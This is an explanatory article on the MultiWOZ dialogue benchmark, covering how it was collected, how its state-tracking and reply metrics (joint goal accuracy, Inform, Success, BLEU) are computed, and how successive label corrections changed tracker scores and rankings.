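# Evaluating conversational systems by slot-filling benchmarks and by human judgement: what MultiWOZ measures and what it misses

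## What are slot-filling dialogue systems, and how was MultiWOZ made?

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or voice. Researchers usually divide these systems into task-oriented ones, which help a user reach a definite goal such as booking a train, and open-domain ones, which converse on any subject with no fixed goal. Developers of task-oriented systems have mostly ranked them by how accurately they fill in a form of named fields. The standard test has been MultiWOZ (2018), a collection of about ten thousand typed conversations between people playing tourists and people playing clerks at an information desk. Developers of open-domain systems have mostly asked people for their opinion. Whether a higher score of either kind means a better conversation depends on what the score measures, which depends on how people built the test.

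*Learning to Memorize in Neural Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Wu, 2019) gives an example of each class. In one, a user wants dinner at six for four people near Taipei, and the system asks about the cuisine, suggests a sushi bar and books it. In the other, a user reports a promotion, plans to celebrate at a bar and complains that friends would rather stay in and watch *Game of Thrones*. Anyone can check whether the first conversation ended in the right reservation, but the second has no comparable outcome to check. Readers will differ on whether the system's congratulations and its joke about drinking too much are good replies or tiresome ones.

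That difference largely explains the two traditions. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019), in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, split a task goal into constraints (a bar, in the centre, that serves beer) and requests (its name, address and phone number). Testers can write both lists before the conversation, and a program can then check the outcome against them. For open conversation, the usual criterion is whether a reply is appropriate, which has proved hard to check automatically. Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, note that the common automatic metrics correlate only weakly with human judgements of open conversation. All but two of the 20 open-domain papers they surveyed included some human evaluation. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, say that researchers still trust human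 ratings most but have not settled how to collect them.

The division was never complete, because researchers also brought people into laboratories to talk to task-oriented systems and fill in questionnaires afterwards. This was slow and expensive, and Deriu and colleagues add that test users tended to forget parts of the goal the experimenters had given them, and so misjudged whether the system had met it. Labelled recordings avoid both problems. Once someone has marked the right answer at every turn of a recorded conversation, testing another system takes little time or money.

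### Slots, states and the parts of a system

A task-oriented system covers a closed domain, and its designers start by listing what it can talk about in an ontology. The ontology names the slots, which are fields the conversation can fill, such as hotel area or train day, and gives the possible values of each. Users can search by informable slots, and they can ask for the values of requestable slots once the system has found something. Many slots are both. *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System* (Wen, Vandyke and colleagues, 2016) describes a system built for Cambridge, England, that let users search 99 restaurants by food, price range and area. Users could also ask for a restaurant's values for those three slots, or for its address, phone number and postcode.

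The dialogue state, which many papers call the belief state, consists of the slots and values the user has specified so far. A request for a cheap Chinese restaurant sets two slots. If the user then asks for one in the north, the state holds three, and if the user changes their mind, the new value replaces the old one. A dialogue act describes what one utterance does. It has a type, such as inform, request or confirm, and usually some slots and values. A question about a phone number becomes request(phone), and the offer of an Italian restaurant called Roma becomes inform(name=Roma, food=Italian).

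The classic system passes each user turn through four components:

1. Language understanding extracts the meaning of the latest utterance. From a request to book a hotel room for Monday the 8th, it should get the domain (hotel), the intent (booking) and one slot with its value (the date).
2. Dialogue state tracking merges this with the earlier turns and predicts the current dialogue state.
3. The policy looks at the state, and at what the database returns for it, and selects the next dialogue act, for instance asking for a missing price range or offering a particular hotel.
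4. Language generation turns that act into a sentence.

Researchers took the second step, state tracking, seriously because systems often misinterpret speech, though with typed text it can look like simple record-keeping. *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge Series* (Williams, Henderson and colleagues, 2014) describes a caller who says "the north uh area" to a restaurant line. The understanding component gives a score of 0.2 to North African food and only 0.1 to the correct reading, an area in the north. A good tracker keeps both possibilities. When the caller next asks for a cheap place in the north, the correct reading scores 0.8 and the tracker can recover. If the tracker had already settled on North African food, the system would have searched for the wrong restaurants.

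The four-part design has well-known drawbacks. Each component needs its own labelled data, an early mistake affects every later component, and when a conversation fails it is hard to tell which component caused it. The alternative is an end-to-end system, which developers train on recorded conversations as one neural network or several connected ones. Wu describes some that learn their own internal representation from the text and need no state labels. Wen and colleagues trained every part from data except the database lookup, but they kept a central state tracker because something had to turn free sentences into a database query. This compromise suited testers, because they can mark a system's dialogue state right or wrong without considering how the rest of the system works.

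### One conversation and its states

*Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (Nekvinda and Dušek, 2021) prints a short MultiWOZ conversation, PMUL1266, with five exchanges. The paper gives only the words, so the dialogue states in the last column below come from applying the definition to what the user has said.

| Exchange | User | Clerk | Dialogue state after the user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wants a train that reaches Birmingham New Street by 16:15 | Asks for the day | train destination = Birmingham New Street; train arrive by = 16:15 |
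| 2 | Will leave on Friday, from Cambridge | Offers train TR2716, leaving at 13:01 and arriving at 15:44, for 75.10 pounds | the above, plus train day = Friday; train departure = Cambridge |
| 3 | Accepts, for three people | Books it for 225.30 pounds and gives a reference number | the above, plus train people = 3 |
| 4 | Also needs information on Queens' College | Gives its location, postcode, phone number and entrance fee | the above, plus attraction name = Queens' College |
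| 5 | Needs nothing more and says goodbye | Thanks the user | unchanged |

The state leaves out much of what a traveller would care about, including the departure time, the fare and the reference number, which all come from the clerk. In the fourth exchange, the user asks for "information" about a college without saying what kind, and the clerk has to guess what a visitor would want to know. The state records that the user named the college, but it can't record whether the clerk guessed well.

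### Before MultiWOZ: the tracking challenges

Scoring a system by its predicted states became a shared practice through the Dialog State Tracking Challenges, a series of competitions that began in 2013. Teams developed trackers on labelled recordings, ran them on unlabelled ones and sent the output to the organisers for scoring. The first challenge used 15,000 telephone dialogues between real bus passengers in Pittsburgh and automated timetable systems. The second and third used 5,510 dialogues in which paid callers rang a tourist information system to find restaurants. Callers almost never changed their goal in the first challenge, but did in about 40 percent of dialogues in the second.

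This is corpus-based evaluation, which scores a system's outputs on recorded dialogues, with no live user. Williams and colleagues chose it so that every team could face the same data and a research group could enter without building a whole dialogue system. They knew that in a live system a better tracker changes what the system asks next, and so what the caller replies, while a recording stays the same. Williams, Raux and colleagues wrote the *Dialog state tracking challenge handbook* for entrants to the first round. It states that the most robust test would be to put the new tracker back into service and measure things like task completion and user satisfaction. As a partial remedy, the organisers included test calls from dialogue systems that did not appear in the training data.

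### How the Cambridge group collected MultiWOZ

The challenges used conversations between people and machines. In *MultiWOZ*, Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) explain why they wanted conversations between people instead. Recording people as they use a machine requires a working system, which rules out new domains, and users tend to simplify their language to suit it. Two programs talking to each other can cover every case, but their language is only as natural as their engineers can make it. Conversations from Twitter or Reddit are natural enough, but they have no database or explicit goal, and systems trained on them are extremely hard to evaluate.

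The Wizard-of-Oz method got around this by having a hidden person, the wizard, play the part of the machine. El Asri, Schulz and colleagues (2017) used it to collect travel-booking conversations for *Frames*. They point out that the method needs almost no existing software, and that human wizards behave in realistic ways that the systems of the time could not support.

Wen and colleagues had already adapted the Wizard-of-Oz method to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They set up one web page for users and another for wizards. Each worker read the conversation so far and added a single turn, so nobody waited for a reply and many conversations could run at once. This produced about 680 restaurant dialogues in about three days, for about 400 US dollars. MultiWOZ applied the same process to tourist services across a whole city.

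Collection began with a program that generated goals for users. It drew constraints at random from an ontology covering seven domains (restaurants, hotels, attractions, trains, taxis, hospitals and the police), sometimes adding a booking, to create a task in one or several domains. Some tasks started with constraints that nothing in the database could satisfy, followed by a fallback, so that the user would have to change the request partway through. In one sample goal, the user looks for a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi, for three people and five nights from Monday. The user then looks for a moderately priced Australasian restaurant in the same area, or a British one if there is none, with a table for the same group at 18:30 on the same day.

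A crowd worker playing the tourist received this goal as written instructions, which appeared gradually as the conversation advanced. Phrases such as "the same group of people" were meant to encourage users to refer back to earlier turns instead of repeating every value, as people do in ordinary talk.

A second worker played the clerk. The clerk read the tourist's message and entered its content in a web form, which searched the database and listed the matching hotels or trains. The clerk then typed a reply, either offering one of them or asking for more detail. The form kept its entries from turn to turn, so its current contents were the dialogue state. The clerks recorded these states as they worked, so nobody had to label them afterwards. The entries became the gold standard, the reference labels that testers use to mark a system's output right or wrong.

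Several workers contributed to each dialogue, on both the user's side and the system's. Each had to read the earlier turns before writing, and Budzianowski and colleagues found only a small share of the resulting dialogues incoherent. Even so, a "user" in MultiWOZ is often several people following a goal that a program chose at random. They wrote the requests in their own words but had no real need for the bookings.

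Dialogue acts took more work to label because no form recorded them. In a first trial, three workers labelled each dialogue, covering about 750 turns, and agreed with a kappa of 0.704. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect.) The group still found many poor labels and many utterances that fitted none of its categories. It expanded the set of acts from 8 to 13 and admitted only workers who had passed two test rounds, after which kappa over 291 turns rose to 0.884. Those workers also reported faults in the conversations themselves, and the group corrected many of them. The agreement figures cover only the dialogue acts. Most later rankings are based on the states, which only one clerk entered at each turn, with no second person labelling them independently. Later researchers found enough errors in the states to issue corrected versions.

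### Size, aims and adoption

MultiWOZ contains 10,438 dialogues written by 1,249 people. Of the dialogues, 3,406 stay within a single domain and average about 9 turns, while 7,032 combine two or more domains and average about 15. The test and development sets each hold 1,000 dialogues, chosen at random from those in which the tourist's task fully succeeded. The test dialogues therefore involve the same kind of clerk, database and goal as the training dialogues. MultiWOZ thus lacks the precaution taken by the challenge organisers, who tested on conversations from an unfamiliar system.

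Budzianowski and colleagues wanted to collect enough highly natural conversations between a tourist and a clerk to serve two groups of researchers. Those who built separate components would get training data and a harder test for each, and those who built end-to-end systems would finally have enough data to work with. The training part of MultiWOZ has 8,438 dialogues, about 3.5 times the 2,425 in the largest earlier corpus in the paper's comparison, which covers in-car requests. The abstract therefore overstates the difference when it describes MultiWOZ as at least ten times larger than all earlier annotated corpora. MultiWOZ was still a real advance in variety, with 24 slots and 4,510 values, against 8 slots and 212 values in the restaurant data from the second tracking challenge.

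MultiWOZ was also harder than an older set of restaurant dialogues. The group ran one tracker on both that set and the restaurant part of MultiWOZ, and it got the whole state correct in 85.5 percent of turns on the older set and 80.9 percent on MultiWOZ. Researchers thus had a free public test with room for improvement. Nekvinda and Dušek count MultiWOZ among the most frequently used dialogue datasets. They attribute its wide use to its size and its complete database, which let people build whole systems on it. For state tracking in particular, they credit its naturalness and the repeated corrections to its labels.

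In their 2018 paper, Budzianowski and colleagues also warned that evaluating a dialogue system without direct interaction with real users can often be misleading. To address this, they reported three automatic measures instead of one when they scored their own response generator.

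## How is a MultiWOZ score computed?

Papers on MultiWOZ report two sets of corpus-based scores. For dialogue state tracking, a script compares the predicted state at each user turn with the state the clerk recorded. For systems that produce replies, a script checks the replies using Inform, Success and BLEU, the three measures Budzianowski and colleagues reported.

### Three ways to score a dialogue state

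The usual tracking scores cover 30 slots. *Transferable Multi-Domain State Generator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Wu, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) leaves out the hospital and police domains, which have few dialogues and none in the test set. It counts a slot separately in each domain, so hotel area and restaurant area are two slots. Hotels have ten slots, restaurants seven, trains six, taxis four and attractions three.

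Joint goal accuracy is the main measure for trackers. A turn scores 1 if the whole predicted state equals the gold state, and 0 if any value is missing, wrong or superfluous:

joint goal accuracy = turns with a fully correct state ÷ all turns

The state carries over from turn to turn, so a mistake usually does too. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking*, ran the tracker SOM-DST on 999 test dialogues and found that 642 ended with a wrong state. The first error in those dialogues mostly came near the start, and the tracker got back to a fully correct state along the way in only 59 of them. One of these recoveries was luck, because the tracker had filled in "expensive" when the user asked for "a nice restaurant", and two turns later the user happened to ask for an expensive one.

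Slot accuracy gives partial credit by looking at each slot separately. Let T be the number of slots (30). Let M be the number that the gold state fills and the tracker leaves empty or gets wrong, and W the number that the tracker fills and the gold state leaves empty. At each turn,

slot accuracy = (T − M − W) ÷ T

and the average over all turns is the tracker's score. Most slots are empty at any moment, and a tracker gets credit for every one it correctly leaves empty. Dey, Kummara and Desarkar (2022), in *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking*, calculate that a tracker which never predicted anything would still score about 81 percent on MultiWOZ 2.1, a corrected version of the data. The tracker that Wu and colleagues built had the full state right in 48.62 percent of turns, but its slot accuracy was 96.92 percent.

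Kim and colleagues proposed relative slot accuracy to deal with this. It replaces T with N, the number of slots that appear in the predicted state, the gold state or both at that turn:

relative slot accuracy = (N − M − W) ÷ N

Unlike slot accuracy, relative slot accuracy ignores slots that are empty in both states. Across ten trackers, the best and worst differed by 1.09 points in slot accuracy and by 5.47 points in relative slot accuracy. If both states are empty, however, N is zero and the turn scores 0, so a tracker gets no credit for correctly recording nothing when the user has only said hello. The choice of measure can also change the ranking. TripPy came first of the ten on joint goal accuracy and eighth on relative slot accuracy.

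### One missed slot

PMUL1266, a five-exchange conversation about a train to Birmingham, shows how far apart these scores can be. Suppose a tracker misses "Friday" in the second exchange, never picks it up, and gets everything else right. From the second exchange on, M is 1 and W is 0.

| Exchange | Slots in the gold state | Slots the tracker has right | Joint goal accuracy | Slot accuracy | Relative slot accuracy |
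|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 30/30 | 2/2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 29/30 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 29/30 | 4/5 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 29/30 | 5/6 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 29/30 | 5/6 |
| Whole dialogue | | | 1/5 = 20% | 146/150 = 97.3% | average = 84.3% |

The tracker made one mistake, and its score is 20, 97.3 or 84.3 percent, depending on the formula. Under joint goal accuracy, that mistake makes four exchanges count as wrong, including the last, where the user only says goodbye. If the tracker had instead missed Queens' College in the fourth exchange, it would have scored 60 percent, because only two exchanges would have been wrong.

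Inherited errors are common. Dey and colleagues found that SOM-DST produced a fully correct state in 3,912 of 7,368 turns but handled the newest information correctly in 6,084, so about 63 percent of its wrong states were wrong only because of something earlier in the conversation. Their measure, flexible goal accuracy, gives such turns partial credit of 1 − e^(−λx), where x is the number of turns since the last new mistake and λ sets how quickly the penalty fades. With λ at 0.5, the tracker that missed Friday would score 1, 0, 0.39, 0.63 and 0.78 for the five exchanges, or 56 percent overall. That seems a fairer score for the tracker's work, but it has little to do with the traveller's interests, because the tracker's score starts to recover in the third exchange, just as the clerk books the train.

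### What the mistake costs the user

The effect of the missing Friday on the traveller depends on the rest of the system. If the policy detects that the day is blank, it can ask again, and the user loses a few seconds. If it goes ahead without a day, it may offer a train on the wrong day. If the tracker had filled in Saturday instead of leaving the slot blank, nothing would have prompted the system to ask, and it might well have booked three people onto a Saturday train. Yet all three scores in the table would be the same, because a wrong value and a missing value each add 1 to M.

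Real outputs vary just as much. Kim and colleagues print one conversation in which the user wants a restaurant table for six on Saturday and a train the same day. The tracker, SOM-DST, recorded Sunday for the table and Tuesday for the train, and left out the number of train passengers. In another, the user asks about a guesthouse's price range, hears that it is moderate, thanks the system and leaves. The tracker failed to record the moderate price range, which is in the gold state, but nobody would have noticed. Both turns score 0 on joint goal accuracy. Their slot accuracy differs, at 90 and 96.7 percent, but only because the first has three errors and the second has one.

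In an example from Dey and colleagues, a user asks for a hotel called Cityroomz, and the clerk mentions that it is in the centre and has zero stars. The user then books a room for four people for two nights from Wednesday. The tracker records the hotel's name and every detail of the booking, but the gold state also lists the central area and the zero stars, as if the user had asked for them. Because the tracker leaves those out, its state matches the gold state at only two of six turns. The user had already named the hotel, so neither slot could have changed which one the system booked.

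### Taking the values out of the replies

A tracker outputs a list of slots and values, which a script can compare directly. Replies are sentences, so researchers first simplify them by delexicalisation, which replaces specific values with placeholders. The clerk's offer of train TR2716 at 13:01 becomes an offer of TRAINID at TIME, and a sentence about any restaurant's location becomes "NAME is located at ADDRESS". Wen and colleagues trained their system on delexicalised sentences so that it could learn one pattern for all restaurants. When the system talked to people, it filled the placeholders from the database entry it had selected.

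The standard MultiWOZ scripts score text that still has placeholders where values such as phone numbers should be, so a system can't lose marks for giving the wrong number. People also can't talk to a system in this form. Nekvinda and Dušek had the source code of twelve systems, and only four included a script for replacing the placeholders with values.

Many of these systems also receive the gold dialogue state instead of predicting it. Budzianowski and colleagues gave it to their reply generator at every turn so that tracking errors would not affect its score. Some later groups did the same, while others tested end-to-end systems that predict the state themselves.

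### Inform and Success, step by step

Inform and Success both concern whole dialogues. Nekvinda and Dušek describe the procedure as follows:

1. The system reads the recorded conversation up to a user turn and generates its own reply. It does this for every user turn. The history it reads always contains the human clerk's earlier replies and never its own.
2. If the reply contains a placeholder for a venue's name or a train number, the script searches the database using the current dialogue state. It stores the result as the system's offer in that domain, replacing any earlier offer.
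3. The script also lists the requestable slots, such as address or postcode, whose placeholders have appeared in the system's replies so far.
4. After the last turn, the script compares the stored offers and the list with the goal that the crowd worker received.

The two rates follow from that comparison:

Inform rate = dialogues in which the last offer fits the goal in every domain ÷ all dialogues

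Success rate = dialogues that pass Inform and in which the system also mentioned every requested item ÷ all dialogues

A system's Success rate can never exceed its Inform rate, because a dialogue has to pass the Inform test to pass the Success test. Scoring scripts define "fits" differently. A search often returns several restaurants, and the original script picks one at random. Nekvinda and Dušek require every entry in the search result to satisfy the goal, and other groups' scripts use other rules.

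A system that does its own tracking and misses Friday would retrieve trains for the whole week. If the user's goal specified Friday, the dialogue would fail the stricter rule but pass a looser one that requires only some overlap between the search result and the goal. A system that receives the gold state could not make this mistake, because the state would include Friday.

The procedure also doesn't check whether a postcode is correct. A placeholder counts as giving the postcode, whatever value would later fill it. The original database doesn't record whether a room or table is free, so if the system says it has booked one, that statement can't be true or false.

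### A user who cannot react

Step 1 has a large effect on what the scores mean, because the user's turns are fixed and were recorded in response to a human clerk. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues, 2022) calls the result a pseudo-dialogue, because it combines recorded user turns with new replies that the user never saw.

Nekvinda and Dušek examine how a system called UBAR handles a short dialogue, SNG0805. The user wants a cheap Chinese restaurant, and the goal also requires its address and postcode. In the recorded dialogue, the human clerk suggests Charlie Chan, in the centre, and offers to book it. UBAR instead says how many restaurants it has found and asks which area the user prefers. The question is reasonable but goes unanswered, because the user's next turn is a recorded reply to the clerk, in which the user says to go ahead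 and book "it" and asks for the address.

UBAR then reports that it has booked a restaurant and gives the address, though it has not yet suggested a restaurant and nobody has given it a day, a time or a number of people. The user says that no booking is needed and asks for the postcode and area, which UBAR provides. The dialogue state now includes the central area, which came from the clerk's suggestion. The search returns three restaurants, all among the four that fit the goal. UBAR has mentioned an address and a postcode, so the dialogue counts as a full success.

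A live user would have told UBAR which area they wanted, and would probably have asked what it had just booked. Lubis and colleagues give a longer example in which the replies fit even less well. The user asks about a hotel's star rating, and the system replies with its area, phone number and postcode. Later the system says it has booked a room, when the human clerk in the original conversation had only proposed a hotel. The user's recorded reply answers the clerk's proposal, so it asks for the reservation that the system has supposedly just made. This dialogue also counts as successful, because all the requested items appear somewhere in the system's replies.

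The mismatch can also lower a good system's score. Nekvinda and Dušek point out that a system must in practice name the venue at the one turn where doing so fits the recorded conversation. A system that asks a sensible question at that turn may not get another natural opening, because the recording carries on as though the user already had the venue's name. The system also never has to deal with a misunderstanding it caused, because the human clerk's reply replaces its own before the next turn. Lubis and colleagues, who found that these rates ranked systems differently than human users did, regard the corpus-based success rate as an approximation at best.

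### BLEU and the combined score

The third measure, BLEU, compares the wording of the system's replies with the clerk's. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, introduced it for machine translation, on the idea that a good translation will share many words and phrases with a human one. The formula, as given in *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013), is

BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

Here p1 is the share of the system's single words that also occur in the human text, p2 is the same share for pairs of consecutive words, and p3 and p4 are for runs of three and four. A word or phrase counts only as many times as it occurs in the human text, so repeating it more often doesn't raise the score. BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score when the output is shorter than the human text. The script adds up the counts over the whole test set before calculating the shares. Most MultiWOZ papers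 multiply the result by 100.

MultiWOZ researchers measure fluency with BLEU, which compares a system's reply with a single recorded one, although a conversation usually allows many good replies. Nekvinda and Dušek list several systems' replies to a user who wants an expensive restaurant in the centre and doesn't care about the cuisine. In the recorded reply, the clerk said how many expensive places there were in the area and recommended a favourite. UBAR's reply also includes the number of places, followed by a question about whether the user has a cuisine preference. HDSA's reply contains a restaurant recommendation and an offer to reserve a table.

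Not counting punctuation, UBAR's reply shares 7 of its 14 words and 5 of its 13 pairs of adjacent words with the clerk's. HDSA's reply shares one of its 8 words, the placeholder for the restaurant's name, and none of its pairs. HDSA's reply is more useful, because UBAR's asks a question the user had just answered, but UBAR's would raise a BLEU score more.

Many papers merge the three measures into one number:

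combined score = BLEU + 0.5 × (Inform + Success)

The better of the two original baselines had a BLEU of 18.9, an Inform rate of 71.33 percent and a Success rate of 60.96 percent. Its combined score is BLEU plus the average of the two rates, 18.9 + 66.15, or about 85.05. In *Structured Fusion Networks for Dialog*, Mehri, Srinivasan and Eskenazi (2019) used the combined score both to choose the best version of their system during development and to report its results. One point of BLEU adds as much to the score as two points of Success, so a system can improve its score equally by imitating the clerks' phrasing a little better or by completing more tasks.

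*Improving Multi-Domain Task-Oriented Dialogue System with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still uses the formula. Its new system beat UBAR by 111.72 to 110.88 on single-domain dialogues. The two had identical Success rates and the new system's BLEU was slightly lower, so its lead came entirely from Inform. The combined score can be computed only on recorded dialogues, because BLEU requires the clerk's reply. In *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture* (2022), the system talks live with a program playing the user, so only Inform and Success are available for those conversations.

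### Why developers use these scores anyway

Even so, the scores keep the low cost that made recordings attractive, and another group with the same outputs and script can check them, except where the original script chooses database entries at random. Lubis and colleagues criticise the Inform and Success rates at length but also call them practical, reproducible and scalable. Their own human trial required 400 conversations with paid workers for each system, which would be hard to repeat after every code change.

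The scores can also help developers find faults. Kim and colleagues broke SOM-DST's results down by domain and found a joint goal accuracy of 49 percent for hotels and 72 percent for trains, so its developers would do well to start with hotels. Developers can also use the gold state to test reply generation separately from state tracking. Budzianowski and colleagues gave the same kind of reply generator gold states on an older set of restaurant dialogues and on MultiWOZ. Its Inform rate was above 99 percent on the older set and about 71 percent on MultiWOZ. Since the generator had the correct states, tracking errors could not explain the difference, which left the way it chose and worded its replies.

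## How far can the labels and the published scores be trusted?

Tracking scores are computed by comparing a tracker's output with the gold states, so where a gold state is wrong, a correct output can be marked as an error. No second person labelled the MultiWOZ states. Between 2019 and 2021, four groups published corrected versions of the data, numbered 2.1 to 2.4, and the original became known as MultiWOZ 2.0. The corrections moved some trackers' scores by more than ten points and changed the trackers' ranking. Separately, research groups computed Inform and Success in different ways but reported them under the same names.

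### Four rounds of corrections

In the first round of corrections, *MultiWOZ 2.1*, Eric, Goel and colleagues (2019) had new workers reread the dialogues turn by turn, then ran scripts to make the values match the database. They changed 32 percent of the state annotations, across 40 percent of turns. Some clerks had recorded values late, as when a user asked for a Turkish restaurant and the clerk entered "Turkish" only at the next turn. Another clerk put "Thursday" in the field for a train's departure time. When a user asked about the Cambridge Belfry, a hotel, the clerk's form also listed an attraction called "belf". The most frequent correction, with 6,279 cases, filled an empty slot with "dontcare", the label for a user who has no preference.

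All this affected only about 2 percent of slot values, but joint goal accuracy counts a turn as correct only if every slot value is right, so a small share of wrong values can make a large share of turns count as wrong.

*MultiWOZ 2.2* (Zang, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) reports 3,128 turns in version 2.1 that still contained values with no basis in the conversation up to that point. One clerk had entered the restaurant One Seven before suggesting it to the user. Another user wanted a taxi to reach a restaurant by the booked time of 11:00, and the clerk entered 10:45. A tracker can't predict how many spare minutes a particular clerk would allow.

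The same value also appeared in many forms, such as "a and b guesthouse" and "a and b guest house". Version 2.2 lists several accepted forms for these slots and gives a tracker credit for any of them. It changed the state at 17.3 percent of user turns, mostly by adding such alternatives. Some changes did not bring the state closer to what the user wanted. When one user asked for a table on Thursday at 5:00, version 2.1 recorded the time as 15:00. Version 2.2 records it as 5:00, which matches the user's words, but somebody booking dinner presumably means 17:00.

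Han, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *MultiWOZ 2.3*, mainly corrected the dialogue act labels, adding 24,405 slots and removing 4,061. To check the result, they relabelled 100 test dialogues by hand. By their strict count, the act labels were right at 69 percent of turns before the corrections and 76 percent after, so about a quarter of turns still had errors. They also changed about 1.3 percent of the slot values in the dialogue states and added 3,340 annotations linking phrases such as "same area" to the earlier value they refer to.

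In *MultiWOZ 2.4*, Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021) corrected only the development and test sets of version 2.1. They went through the labels twice in a month, doing the work themselves instead of hiring crowd workers. They changed the state in about 40 percent of test turns and 64 percent of test dialogues. Most often, the clerk had left out something the user had mentioned or entered something nobody had mentioned. For example, after one user had said only "I am planning a trip in Cambridge", the gold state recorded that the user didn't care whether the hotel had internet. Ye and colleagues also removed many details that only the clerk had supplied, the kind of label that made SOM-DST lose marks in the Cityroomz dialogue.

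Five computer science students then compared the old and new labels on 50 test dialogues. They preferred the new ones in around 20 percent of cases and the old ones in about 1 percent, and they agreed closely with one another (kappa 0.92).

### The same tracker on five versions

Two trackers have results on every version: TRADE, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2019, and SUMBT. Ye and colleagues give these joint goal accuracies:

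| Version | TRADE (%) | SUMBT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 48.62 | 48.81 |
| 2.1 | 45.60 | 49.01 |
| 2.2 | 46.60 | 49.70 |
| 2.3 | 49.20 | 52.90 |
| 2.4 | 55.05 | 61.86 |

Trackers' scores can fall when a benchmark's labels improve. All five trackers that Eric and colleagues tested, including TRADE, scored 2 to 4 points lower after the first round of corrections, which surprised the researchers. The drop seems to be partly because the correct labels were harder to predict. The corrections added so many "dontcare" labels that one tracker left a slot empty 748 times where the gold state had "dontcare", compared with 331 times before.

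TRADE's 9.45-point gain on version 2.4 is easier to interpret because the training data did not change from version 2.1. The gain must come from changes to the labels used to select and test the model. On balance, nearly one turn in ten was scored wrong under the old labels but right under the new ones.

The corrections also limit how well an accurate tracker could score on version 2.1. About 40 percent of test states differ between versions 2.1 and 2.4, so a tracker that reproduced 2.4 perfectly would have scored only about 60 percent on 2.1, or a little more if the scoring script ignored spelling differences. Ye and colleagues put the best published result on 2.1 at around 60 percent. Trackers at that level had little left to gain from being right more often, but they could still gain by learning the clerks' habits, because the training labels came from clerks with the same habits.

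### Similar conversations with different labels

Some labelling faults show up only when similar dialogues are compared. *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ* (Qian, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) makes this comparison. In one pair of dialogues, both users want an architectural attraction in the centre, both clerks suggest All Saints Church, and both users accept and ask for more information. The church's name is in one gold state and missing from the other. Either choice is defensible, since one clerk may have recorded only what the user supplied and the other whatever the user had agreed to. But training on both gives a tracker no basis for predicting which practice the next clerk will follow.

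Qian and colleagues started from version 2.2. They added the missing values to the test set by hand and to the rest of the data with text-matching rules they wrote. They report the share of affected dialogues as 70 percent in their abstract and 66 percent in their introduction, but their detailed counts come to 74.2 percent of training dialogues and 71.5 percent of test dialogues. For comparison, Zang and colleagues had changed states in 28.2 percent of dialogues when they made version 2.2.

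The paper reports that the corrections improved joint goal accuracy by "7-10%", meaning percentage points. Compared with version 2.1, TRADE's accuracy rose from 44.4 to 55.2 percent, SimpleTOD's from 54.7 to 62.1, and that of a tracker built on the language model BART from 57.9 to 67.4. These gains of 7.4 to 10.8 points are relative increases of 14 to 24 percent. Compared with version 2.2, the gains are 8.5 to 11.4 points.

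Ye and colleagues handled the same inconsistency in nearly the opposite way. Qian and colleagues mostly added details that the clerk had supplied, including names, areas and price ranges, while Ye and colleagues removed such details, except for the name of a venue that the user asked more about. TRADE scored 55.2 percent on one set of labels and 55.05 percent on the other. The two tests are not equivalent, because Qian and colleagues had also corrected the training data. Still, the score seems to depend more on following one rule throughout than on which rule it is, and it doesn't show which rule would serve a traveller better.

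### What noisy labels do to a ranking

If label errors were random, they would lower every score and narrow the gaps between them, but they would not favour any tracker. With 40 percent of states wrong, a true lead of ten points would shrink to about six. The first round of corrections is fairly consistent with this, since the five trackers that Eric and colleagues tested finished in the same order on MultiWOZ 2.0 and 2.1, though one lead shrank from 2.1 points to 0.1.

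The clerks' errors were not random, though, and trackers differ in how they cope with them. Ye and colleagues ran eight trackers on versions 2.1 and 2.4:

| Tracker | 2.1 (%) | Rank on 2.1 | 2.4 (%) | Rank on 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 56.36 | 1 | 73.62 | 1 |
| TripPy | 55.18 | 2 | 64.75 | 3 |
| SAVN | 54.86 | 3 | 60.55 | 5 |
| SimpleTOD | 51.75 | 4 | 57.18 | 7 |
| SOM-DST | 51.24 | 5 | 66.78 | 2 |
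| SUMBT | 49.01 | 6 | 61.86 | 4 |
| PIN | 48.40 | 7 | 58.92 | 6 |
| TRADE | 45.60 | 8 | 55.05 | 8 |

SimpleTOD was half a point ahead of SOM-DST on the old labels and almost ten points behind it on the new ones. SAVN led SUMBT by 5.9 points on the old labels but trailed it by 1.3 on the new ones. Ye and colleagues suggest that SAVN gained little from the new labels because it already converted variant spellings to a standard form. SimpleTOD may have gained little because it writes out each value itself, while trackers such as TRADE can copy values from the conversation.

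The old labels correctly placed the best tracker first and the worst last, with nearly 11 points between them, but they were unreliable for ranking the trackers in between. Comparisons across versions are even less reliable. Comparing TRADE's result on 2.4 with STAR's on 2.1, for example, would wrongly suggest that the two trackers are about equally good.

Research groups also cleaned the labels in their own ways before scoring. SimpleTOD's developers corrected part of the test set, and TripPy's developers built a table of values to treat as equivalent. Han and colleagues raised SUMBT's score on version 2.3 from 52.9 to 54.5 percent just by preparing the data with a different script. A model's scores on nominally the same version therefore vary from paper to paper. On version 2.1, SimpleTOD scores 51.75 percent in Ye and colleagues' comparison and 54.7 percent in Qian and colleagues'. SOM-DST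 scores 51.24 percent in Ye and colleagues' comparison and 53.1 percent in Han and colleagues'.

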